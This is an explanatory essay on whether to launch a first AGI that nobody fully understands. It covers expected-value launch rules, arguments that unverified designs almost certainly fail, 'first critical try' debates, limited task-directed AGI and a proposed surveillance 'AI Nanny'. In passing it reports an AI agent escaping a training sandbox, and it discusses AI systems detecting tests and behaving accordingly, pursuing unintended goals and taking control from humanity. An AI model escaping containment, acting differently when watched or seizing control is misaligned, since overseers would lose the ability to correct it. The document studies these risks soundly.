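# Is an Unsafe First Artificial General Intelligence Worse Than None? The Case For and Against Delaying a Design Nobody Fully Understands

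## The question, the options and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can do. Several companies are trying to build one, and they may succeed before they understand what they have made. Suppose a team has a system ready to run but cannot show that it is safe. The team can launch it now, wait and study the design, or decide never to launch it.

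Writers have disagreed about this choice for about twenty years. One side expects a powerful system that nobody fully understands to kill or disempower everyone, and would rather have no AGI than that one. The other side argues that during a delay people will keep dying of diseases an AGI might cure, and that someone more careless might launch first. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because people use the phrase "worse than none" to compare an unsafe AGI with quite different alternatives.

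### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in their details. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the launch essay of the institute, a forum Google DeepMind opened in September 2026, defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The exact threshold matters little to the decision whether to launch a system, which depends on whether the system could do lasting harm if its makers got it wrong.

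A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than humans in almost every field. Many people expect one to follow soon after AGI through an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid growth in capability as an AI system improves itself or its successors. If they are right, launching an AGI in effect means launching a superintelligence too, which is why arguments about one often turn into arguments about the other.

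A system is *aligned* if its makers, or humanity, would endorse its goals and behaviour. The two may disagree, but most of the launch debate concerns systems that neither would endorse. Older texts use "Friendly" instead. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used the word to mean benevolent, not pleasant in manner.

An *unverified design* is one whose makers cannot show, by proof, theory or adequate testing, that it will be safe at full capability. Such a design may be safe, but its makers cannot know that it is.

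To *launch* is to put the system into use at a scale where nobody could undo a failure. Running it inside a sealed test environment is not a launch as long as the seal holds, which developers cannot take for granted. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. There may also be no single moment of launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates the longer people use it, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Referring to a single launch date combines these dangers, but the simplification is useful because it keeps the choice in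 view.

The *catastrophe probability* is the chance that launching a given system at a given time kills or permanently disempowers humanity. A world in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines therefore counts as a catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Some authors instead give a hazard, which is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened already. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. Unlike a probability, H can exceed 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a worked example, which corresponds to an H of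 about 1.39.

The *rate of safety progress* is the fraction by which a year of further work reduces the catastrophe probability. At a rate of 20 percent, a probability of 40 percent falls to 32 percent after one year and 25.6 percent after two. If p₀ is the starting probability and r is the rate, the probability after t years is p₀ × (1 − r)^t. But waiting also exposes us to other losses, and the *background hazard* is the yearly chance of such a loss. The loss may be an individual death or a catastrophe from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic.

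People with different moral outlooks weigh those losses differently. On a *person-affecting view*, we judge outcomes by how they affect people who already exist, so a delay in which many of them die of old age is a great loss. On an *impersonal view*, we judge outcomes by all the lives they contain, including those of possible future people, so a few decades of delay matter little compared with the loss of the whole human future.

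The *lead* is how much time the leading developer has over the next, and it limits how long that developer can wait alone and still be first. An *overhang* is unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

### Worse than what?

One alternative to launching an unsafe AGI is never building AGI at all. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that whether to build AGI comes logically before how to align it, and that the builders should have to show the risks are manageable, though it does not call for a ban. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in the company's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the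 same choice between launching and never launching in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and concludes that launching is better for people now alive, even at very high risk.

The question changes if the alternative to the unsafe system is a safer AGI some years later, rather than no AGI at all. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they object to rushing when we could take the time to do it properly. Dario Amodei (2026) makes a similar comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wants to slow down without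 stopping, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. They disagree about how bad the odds are today and how long it would take to improve them.

If the team holds back and a rival launches a less safe AGI, the delay will have produced neither a world without AGI nor a safer one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this risk mathematically. In the model, the chance of an aligned AGI is near zero for a developer who does no safety testing, and it approaches certainty as the time spent on safety grows without limit. But a developer who keeps testing may lose the race. Companies face this pressure in practice. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports, and argues for shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind.

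Amodei names all three alternatives in one sentence of his September essay, where he writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Most contributors are less explicit about the alternatives, so two people may agree that a system carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and still give opposite advice. One may assume the alternative is a careful launch ten years later, and the other that it is a competitor's launch next spring.

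A 2025 argument over an old plan shows how this happens. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* criticizes the supposed plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, to build a world-altering Friendly AI itself around 2013. Others in the discussion dispute how far MIRI ever had such a plan. Among other faults, the post says that no small team could ever be confident enough to justify launching such an AI, so the plan was pointless unless the team was reckless. One commenter agrees that the plan was very bad but says this doesn't settle the matter, since its defenders thought every other plan was worse. The commenter adds that arguing against the plan requires comparing it with an alternative, and if the preferred alternative is that nobody on Earth builds superintelligence, the dispute becomes whether that is feasible.

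That seems right, but it means a team cannot pick the comparison that suits it. The alternative to launching is what would actually happen if the team held back, which depends on rivals, governments and how the team used the time.

### The rule and an example

The standard way to set out such a choice is to compare expected values: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. The team should launch if the chance of success times the value of success, plus the chance of failure times the value of failure, exceeds the value of waiting. In symbols, let p be the catastrophe probability, S the value of a successful launch, F the value of a failed one, and W the value of waiting. Here W covers whatever follows from not launching now, including the case where the team never launches. Then the rule is to launch if

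(1 − p) × S + p × F > W.

Solving for p gives the highest risk worth taking:

p < (S − W) / (S − F).

So long as success is better than failure, a better alternative (a higher W) always means that the team should accept less risk.

The numbers in this example are invented. A catastrophe scores 0, a world with an aligned AGI scores 100, and a world that never gets AGI scores 30. If the team's system has a 40 percent probability of catastrophe, launching it now has an expected score of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. If the team waits ten years, safety work reduces that probability by about 13 percent a year, to 10 percent, and the delay itself subtracts 5 points, so waiting has an expected score of 90 − 5 = 85. A careless rival's system has an 80 percent probability of catastrophe and an expected score of 20.

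| What happens if the team holds back | Value of holding back | Highest risk worth taking | Verdict at 40 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AGI | 30 | 70 percent | Launch |
| The team launches a safer AGI in ten years | 85 | 15 percent | Wait |
| A careless rival launches now | 20 | 80 percent | Launch |

The system, the odds and the stakes are the same in every row. Only the alternative changes, and the verdict changes with it, from launch to wait and back to launch.

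Real teams face some chance of each outcome. Let q be the chance that the careless rival launches during the ten years of waiting, and suppose that otherwise the safer launch goes ahead. Waiting is then worth 85 × (1 − q) + 20 × q, or 85 − 65q, which is more than 60 if q is below about 38 percent. With these numbers, even a team that agreed on everything about its own design would still have to estimate how likely the rival is to launch.

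The choice also depends on the scores. A person who likes the present world better, and gives a future without AGI 70 points instead of the table's 30, should prefer never launching to a launch worth 60. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what the builders do. The rule can account for this if we let p vary with the time and care the team spends, as it does in the row for the ten-year wait. But the rule leaves out consent, whatever the value of p. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the families of the sick whether they agree to have their own lives risked for a possible cure.

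### Where the dispute took shape

Yudkowsky at first favoured speed. In *SITE*, a message dated 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced "The Plan to Singularity", a scheme to reach smarter-than-human intelligence by 2010 through open-source AI development. MIRI also started in 2000, aiming to get there as fast as possible. MIRI (2024) explains in a history of its strategy that its founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

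Yudkowsky described his change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post of 30 September 2008. In late 2002 he had realized that his AI proposals of 1997 would have ended in disaster, and decided not to proceed until he knew it was safe. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that a group working this way would probably not be first, and argued for making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible. Yudkowsky replied that having a rival close behind doesn't make the problem any easier. In terms of the rule, Legg put W low, at roughly the value of a careless rival's launch. Yudkowsky thought p was so close to 1 for any half-understood design that launching it would be hardly better than letting the rival go ahead.

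Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later. He had first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to an article that *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* summarises, and the company was founded after an introduction by Yudkowsky to the investor Peter Thiel. Legg is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls, Constantin reports.

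In 2008 neither man had a system to launch. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. By November he was describing it as surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). If he is right, some team will have to make this choice before the end of 2029.

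## Why a poorly understood design might almost certainly fail

A team that puts the catastrophe probability of its design at 40 percent has to think hard about rivals and delays. At 99 percent there is much less to think about. On the scores used in the earlier example, where a catastrophe is worth 0 and an aligned AGI 100, launching at 99 percent risk is worth 1 point. Every alternative in the example was worth more, even the careless rival's launch at 20. (Anyone who accepts 99 percent for a cautious team would have to raise the rival's figure too, and then neither launch is worth much.)

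So a lot depends on whether there is good reason to put the probability of failure that high. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that there is. In his view, a team that half understands its design has roughly the same chance of success as someone holding a lottery ticket, rather than a modest chance that a bit more effort might improve.

### A fixed pass mark

Before he changed his mind in late 2002, Yudkowsky had careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge, and he thought they allowed for the possibility of a basic error. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that he had been asking which course was wisest and had missed that even the wisest available course can be fatal.

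Yudkowsky came to believe that AGI has a fixed pass mark rather than a grading curve, so being the best project in the field is not enough. In the comments he compares the problem to a "sheer blank wall", which gets no lower for a team that is short of time. He says there is nobody to negotiate with, so a team can't expect the partial credit that people used to negotiating expect for getting most of the way.

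Yudkowsky also argues that the people who understand a field least will see the least risk, because they can't know the consequences of breaking rules they don't know. When he told other researchers that their proposals would end badly, they answered that he couldn't be certain. To him this was like asking how anyone can be sure of not winning the lottery. He compares going ahead in ignorance to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine.

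That is a good argument against treating one's own ignorance as a sign of safety. But ignorance can justify caution even when there turns out to be no danger, so it doesn't show that failure is likely. To get from "we cannot tell" to "we would almost certainly fail", Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that nearly all the designs we might try would fail. His reason is that there are far more ways to miss the target than to hit it.

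### The 150-bit key

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on the essay, explained the small target with a comparison from cryptography. Suppose a key has 150 bits, each 0 or 1, and you have worked out the first 100. Nesov argued that finding ten more at the last minute to "maximise" your chances is useless unless you also find the other 40.

If 50 bits of a key are missing, there are 2^50 possible keys, about 1.1 quadrillion. Learning ten of those bits reduces the number to 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. A single guess is then 1,024 times more likely to be right, but it will still almost certainly be wrong. The chance becomes noticeable only when very few bits are missing, and with three missing it is one in eight. If a team's understanding of its design grew in this way, the team could make real progress for years without usefully improving its chance of success.

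Nesov thinks alignment resembles the key because human morality is so complicated. He argues that an AI would not form the concept of human morality by itself, and would be even less likely to make it a goal. Getting it almost right might not be enough either. For example, a system that learned everything people value except variety might work out the single best hour of human experience and repeat it forever.

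He also says it would be strange to find a solution that you know has a 1 percent chance of being correct. Anyone who understood the problem well enough to know that would probably go on to find a solution they were 99 percent sure of, and unforeseen events would then lower the figure somewhat. If so, few designs have a 40 percent chance, because a design will probably work if its builders understand it and almost certainly fail if they don't. But a team can be unsure which kind of design it has, and then 40 percent is a reasonable estimate given what it knows.

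Nesov's standard is less absolute than it sounds. If doom were otherwise 99.9 percent certain, he would launch a plan with a known 1 percent chance of working, and he would accept superintelligent lobsters if there were reason to think they would lead to a good outcome. He rejects plans whose makers have no basis for estimating the chance of success.

The comparison with a key has a weakness, however, because a computer that tries a billion combinations a second can get through every combination of 40 missing bits in about 18 minutes. Such a key is secure only if the lock limits the number of guesses, so Nesov's argument also depends on the claim that a team gets just one. Developers also don't have to guess the bits blindly, because they can let a system learn from human examples, and today's language models have evidently learned a great deal about what people value. This leaves Nesov's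 other worry, that a system may have the concept without making it a goal.

### A billion chances to go wrong

Even a system that starts with the right goals must keep them while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky raised this problem in reply to Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Fox and Sotala preferred a 40 percent chance of achieving a method that gives a 40 percent promise of safety, or 16 percent overall, to a 10 percent chance of achieving perfect safety. Yudkowsky answered that people content with such an estimate would never study their design closely enough to discover that its chance of doom was near 100 percent, not 60.

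Suppose that each change a system makes to itself has a chance e of spoiling its goals, and that every change is a fresh roll of the dice. The chance that the goals survive n changes is (1 − e)^n. Yudkowsky imagined a billion changes, which gives these results:

| Chance that one change spoils the goals | Expected failures in a billion changes | Chance that the goals survive them all |
|---|---|---|
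| One in a million | 1,000 | About 1 in 10^434 |
| One in a billion | 1 | 37 percent |
| One in a trillion | 0.001 | 99.9 percent |

An error rate that would be excellent in most engineering leaves almost no chance of survival, while a rate a million times lower makes survival nearly certain. Testing would be a poor way to tell such systems apart, because the makers would have to watch several billion changes to distinguish one failure in a billion from one in a trillion. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something closer to proof, and he thought it might be possible because a computer chip is a very predictable environment. He did not expect the result to be perfectly safe.

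The chance of failure depends heavily on the number of changes, though, and nobody knows how many there will be. Developers today mostly train a new model to replace the last one. If there were 30 such generations before the problem was solved for good, and each had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, there would be a 74 percent chance that none of them did.

The assumption that the failures are independent matters even more. An AI might check all its changes by the same method, with a 60 percent chance that the method is sound and no change ever spoils the goals, and a 40 percent chance that it misses a fatal error once in a million changes. The survival chance is then 60 percent, because a sound method works every time. Putting the average failure rate of 0.4 in a million into the formula, as if the failures were independent, gives a survival chance of about 1 in 10^174.

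Yudkowsky could accept all this, since his aim was a design in which the failures would not be independent, but it limits what the calculation proves. A system that takes a new risk with each change is almost certain to fail, but an unverified design may not work that way. The risk may also fall as the system improves. An AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to check its own changes, and a more capable one should check them better. If the chance of failure starts at 1 percent and halves with every change, the goals have about a 98 percent chance of surviving an unlimited number of changes. However, an AI that is good at protecting its goals will also protect bad ones.

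Commenters on Fox and Sotala's post disagreed about whether safeguards would fail independently. One favoured using many imperfect safeguards, so that an error in one would not defeat the whole. Three barriers that each fail 10 percent of the time let through one threat in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if whatever beats one beats them all. Another commenter thought a superhuman mind would be virtually certain to find a weakness common to every barrier, and the first replied that this gave the AI magical powers. Pessimists therefore treat failures as independent across changes over time but linked across barriers, while optimists tend to do the opposite. Either combination could be right, but showing that it is requires knowing how a particular system fails.

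### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, complained that nobody there had written down the whole argument, so he did it himself. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) uses the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. The essay rests this claim on four premises.

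One argument is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel found this plausible but was not convinced, because great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, a commenter argued along similar lines that an AGI without empathy would miss out on endless gains from cooperation. Others asked what people could offer it. One answer was comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading. Nesov replied that this only makes trading better than ignoring the other party. A powerful AGI could also take its partner apart and use the material for something more productive, an option that traders in human societies mostly lack.

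Goertzel returned to the point two years later in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute. They discussed an AI whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Both men had defined intelligence by how well a system achieves its goals, whatever they are, so Muehlhauser is right on the logic. But his argument shows only that a brilliant mind could have such a goal, not how often developers would produce one.

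Another premise is that human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for them. Goertzel objected that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and seem fairly robust. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the people who held those values had much the same kind of brain. The variety of their values is therefore little evidence of how far a differently built mind could depart from human values.

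The argument also depends on a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought this possible but saw no way to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for predicting a slow takeoff, now thinks one only 40 percent likely. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

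The argument's final premise is that a hard takeoff from any design that is not provably safe would very likely produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely that was, and he thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems. His main complaint about the whole argument was that its supporters had shown a frightening outcome to be possible and then treated it as likely.

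The arithmetic partly supports Goertzel. For catastrophe to be 95 percent likely by this route, a hard takeoff and a bad ending to it would each have to be about 97.5 percent likely. Someone who puts the takeoff at 60 percent and the bad ending at 90 percent gets a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, though that is a minimum because a slow takeoff could also end badly. Goertzel also doubted that anyone could ever prove a practical AGI safe, in which case a team that insisted on proof would never launch one.

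### Between passing and failing

The argument so far assumes that missing the target means catastrophe. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* doubted this, arguing that how much of today's civilisation survives into the far future is a matter of degree, as is the chance that our successors keep some humans around out of historical interest. Someone replied that there are a thousand ways to lose, and that any future with "six billion corpses" is one of them. The first commenter answered that most arrangements of a 747's parts won't fly, but that knowing this is of little use in planning a flight. The response was that many single faults could also bring the aircraft down during a flight.

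This exchange matters to the launch decision because the value of launching depends on what happens when a design misses the target. Suppose a design has a 1 percent chance of hitting the target, with a hit worth 100 points and a catastrophe worth 0. If every miss is a catastrophe, launching is worth 1 point. If 20 percent of the misses leave people in a tolerable world worth 40 points, launching is worth about 9 points, nearly all of it from the misses, and the probability of catastrophe is 79 percent instead of 99. So even a correct proof that the target is tiny would not show that launching means almost certain death unless nearly all the misses were also shown to be fatal.

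Yudkowsky expects failure because people use things a superintelligence could put to other purposes. In a footnote to his 2026 essay on *Irretrievability*, he argues that even a group of superintelligences that kept one another in check would not go out of their way to spare the Earth and its sunlight, because they would do better by bargaining among themselves and leaving people out. On this view, a powerful system could harm us without hating anyone if it had no reason to leave us what we need. A failed design seems more likely to produce such a system than one that happens to keep us comfortable, though how much more likely is a guess.

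The commenter who defended a range of outcomes also saw a practical danger. People who believe that only a pass counts may gamble everything on getting one.

### What the 2025 book kept and changed

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

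Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI today. Nobody writes down a modern system's goals. A training process adjusts a huge number of internal numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and developers cannot tell from those numbers what goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a system is grown, not crafted. Since training rewards behaviour, it can produce any motive that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, including many that will lead to different behaviour once the system has new options. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar provided energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that provide none. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise pursue whatever odd preferences it ended up with, that people would be unable to stop it, and that a world where humans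 thrive would be the best way to satisfy very few of those possible preferences.

The last step again relies on the small target. The argument also keeps the fixed pass mark, and on the book's website Yudkowsky and Soares write that a rush for the benefits of superintelligence would bring "worse than nothing". But the cause of failure is different. In 2008 Yudkowsky criticised programmers who lacked a theory, and his remedy was to work one out before writing any code. In the book, he and Soares criticise a way of building AI that may produce capable systems without anyone ever having a theory, so their remedy is political, a worldwide halt.

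The argument also applies to an AI that understands us. In 2008 Nesov imagined a system that would start out as a "killer jinni" with no real grasp of what its makers wanted. In a footnote to the *Irretrievability* essay, Yudkowsky says that the problem with a superintelligence is its preferences, not its understanding. If so, the missing bits of Nesov's key have to make the system care about human values, but don't have to describe them, since it can learn what they are.

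Not all reviewers were persuaded. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found examples that did not quite make sense and premises that the book never fully explained. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work on AI and had been told that their work would destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that the book offers parables where readers would expect evidence, and that no one can test its central claims. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the case as open. The complaint about testing has some force against a risk estimate as high as 99 percent, but it applies equally to a low estimate, since nobody has run a safe experiment on a superintelligence that came out well.

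Goertzel repeated in 2025, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, that the pessimists slide from "we can't rule it out" to "it will almost certainly happen". He also sharpened his answer to the premise about random minds, arguing that choosing a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult and that no developer will do it. Instead, he says, developers will make "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people. He grants that any level of intelligence could in theory go with any values, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values. His example is that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles.

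The example of mammals does little to support his case. They raise their young and many live in groups, which could explain both their intelligence and their compassion, and an AI has no such history. A commenter in the 2010 discussion had already said that an evolved mind need not feel anything for creatures its ancestors never dealt with. The point about random minds is stronger, and it does defeat the argument as Goertzel reconstructed it in 2010. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument no longer depends on an AI's mind being drawn at random. They accept that training selects heavily, but say it selects for good behaviour under training conditions, which many different motives would produce. Natural selection is an imperfect guide to how often this goes wrong, because AI developers can look at the results, change what they reward and train again, as long as the system is too weak to stop them.

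### Only one attempt

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect disaster, and *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* picks out two of them as the most important. The first is that alignment has to work the first time anyone runs an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure there would kill everyone. The second is that whatever developers did to align the system under safe conditions must carry over to dangerous ones. According to the post, the first is hard to dismiss because new software so rarely works straight away.

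Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, connects the first critical try to the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People can survive a failure before that point and learn from it, but they may not be able to afterwards.

The fullest defence of this view is Yudkowsky's (2026) *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which takes its examples from engineering and war. One is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years. Its engineers could correct mistakes from Earth by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This broke the radio link they needed to send a correction, and they never regained contact.

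NASA launched another probe, Mars Observer, in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, and lost it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had tested the equipment, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. France spent the 1930s building the Maginot Line based on the lessons of the First World War. Its generals thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to respond. They were wrong, and France fell before it could apply what it learned from the mistake.

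Yudkowsky thinks AI is a harder case than any of these. A theory of how to survive a superintelligence has to come from experiments that don't kill everyone, which means experiments on weaker systems. If those systems reason well, they know they couldn't win, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a system that could win would do. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. He says he never believed that anyone could get alignment right by pure theory. In his view, good engineers succeed at such projects mainly by refusing the ones they don't understand well enough. For example, an aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal, however careful the testing.

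Having only one attempt does not make failure likely, though. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay points out that Germany also had just one attempt in 1940, and its plan worked. Both sides in a war get only one attempt, and one side often wins. Another commenter argues that failure depends on whether a system goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. On this view, Viking 1 could no longer be steered, the Mars Observer team didn't know they were off course, and France misjudged both the German army's speed and its own.

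### How much carries over

The more serious disagreement is about how much people can learn beforehand. Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try and the claim that nothing learned before that try can help. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he holds only the first. They accept that people learn something from earlier experiments, as NASA did from earlier space probes, but question whether they learn enough. That reply seems fair to Yudkowsky, but it makes the dispute one of degree, which his examples can't settle. A lost probe shows that careful preparation sometimes falls short, but not how often preparation for superintelligence would.

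Sam Marks, an alignment researcher the defenders had criticised, replied in the same discussion. He agrees that there will be critical tries and that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he expects preparation with weaker AIs to change that chance substantially. Researchers can study alignment on the weaker systems, use them to do some of the research, and make the world harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how much time they have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the next ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky describes ways this work could fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to think it will succeed.

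Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is much closer to Yudkowsky but stops short of his conclusion. In a comment on the essay, he separates the two words in "first critical". An attempt is *critical* if failure would be unacceptable, and *first* to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything before it. Sending astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that flew safely is critical but hardly a first. The launch of a powerful AI is likely to be both. The system may have a new design and, unlike a rocket, may be able to tell whether it is being tested and behave accordingly.

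This definition also suggests how to make such attempts less dangerous. Tests realistic enough to fool the AI would make the real launch less of a first attempt. Monitoring, and tools that reveal what a system is thinking, might catch a failure while people could still act on it, so the attempt would no longer be critical. One commenter objected that a company that caught its AI misbehaving would carry on anyway, because a competitor would otherwise catch up.

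Kokotajlo expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any of them might go wrong. If there were only one attempt, and the builders were no more overoptimistic than people usually are, he would put the chance of success at about two thirds. At those odds, the chance of getting through two independent attempts would be 44 percent, through five 13 percent, and through ten less than 2 percent. This is Yudkowsky's compounding argument with a handful of steps instead of a billion. Both versions are weaker if the first success comes from a method that also works for later systems, because the remaining attempts would then be much safer than the first. Kokotajlo expects AIs to find such a method eventually, but thinks they will have to get through more than one dangerous generation first.

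He then factors in the companies' secrecy, the general lack of understanding of how AI works and the pressure to race, and estimates an 80 or 90 percent chance that the companies will lose control if they keep to their present plans. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower because governments might agree on rules that would slow the race and let more of the attempts be rehearsed.

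## Whether a deliberately limited first system is safer

Kokotajlo's figures are for companies that keep building the most capable systems they can. A cautious team could instead build a weaker AGI on purpose, one that can do one important job and not much else. If each added ability brings some danger, it makes sense to leave out the ones the job doesn't need.

### The least dangerous thinking that will do

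Arbital's *Minimality principle*, an article on a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, turns this into a rule for the first AGI. The system should carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent the AGIs built soon after it from destroying the world six months later. The article measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires, not by how risky its actions look. A plan involving a great deal of heavy machinery may require only engineering, while a plan to send a few polite emails to heads of government may require a superhuman grasp of how to manipulate people. In that case the principle favours the machinery.

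The same rule applies inside the system. An AGI that looks for ways to reach a goal in every field, from chemistry to politics, may find methods its makers never considered. It may sometimes need to search that widely, so the article suggests that designers confine routine work to a single field and that operators approve each wider search and check what it finds.

But a system that can stop every other AGI project could also do great harm if it went wrong, so even the least dangerous system that could do this might be very dangerous.

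Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a limited system that follows human orders one at a time and can complete each with a limited amount of effort and resources. Bostrom calls this a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can ask its users what they mean, and they only have to explain the task. Telling a system to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything people value, so the target is larger than in the small-target argument. *Task-directed AGI* claims only that building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

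One difficulty is giving a system a task that ends. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* takes its example from the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise, and always picks the plan with the highest expected score. Although it can't score more than 1, it has reason to keep adding water after the cauldron looks full, because its camera might be faulty and it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. If the first bucket makes success 99 percent likely and another makes it 99.99 percent likely, the extra bucket improves the expected score, and so does every bucket after that.

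A better rule is to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, so that one bucket is enough. But the rule also allows flooding the workshop, which has a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron too. Designers would need a further rule against side effects, and they would have to check that no part of the system, such as its memory manager, has an open-ended goal of its own.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* argues that limiting what a system can do is no easier. An AGI doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for thinking about planes, so designers can't limit one ability without affecting the other. Becoming more capable also helps with almost any task, so designers would have to suppress the tendency to gain capabilities in many places at once.

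### A nanny for two centuries

A year after rejecting the Singularity Institute's demand for proof, Goertzel (2011) proposed a system that would itself hold off superintelligence. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* describes an AGI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would help end disease and scarcity, and prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Meanwhile, humanity would study how to create a superintelligence that turned out well. Goertzel thought that nobody could halt technology, that small groups would become able to do more and more damage with it, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a reliably benevolent superintelligence.

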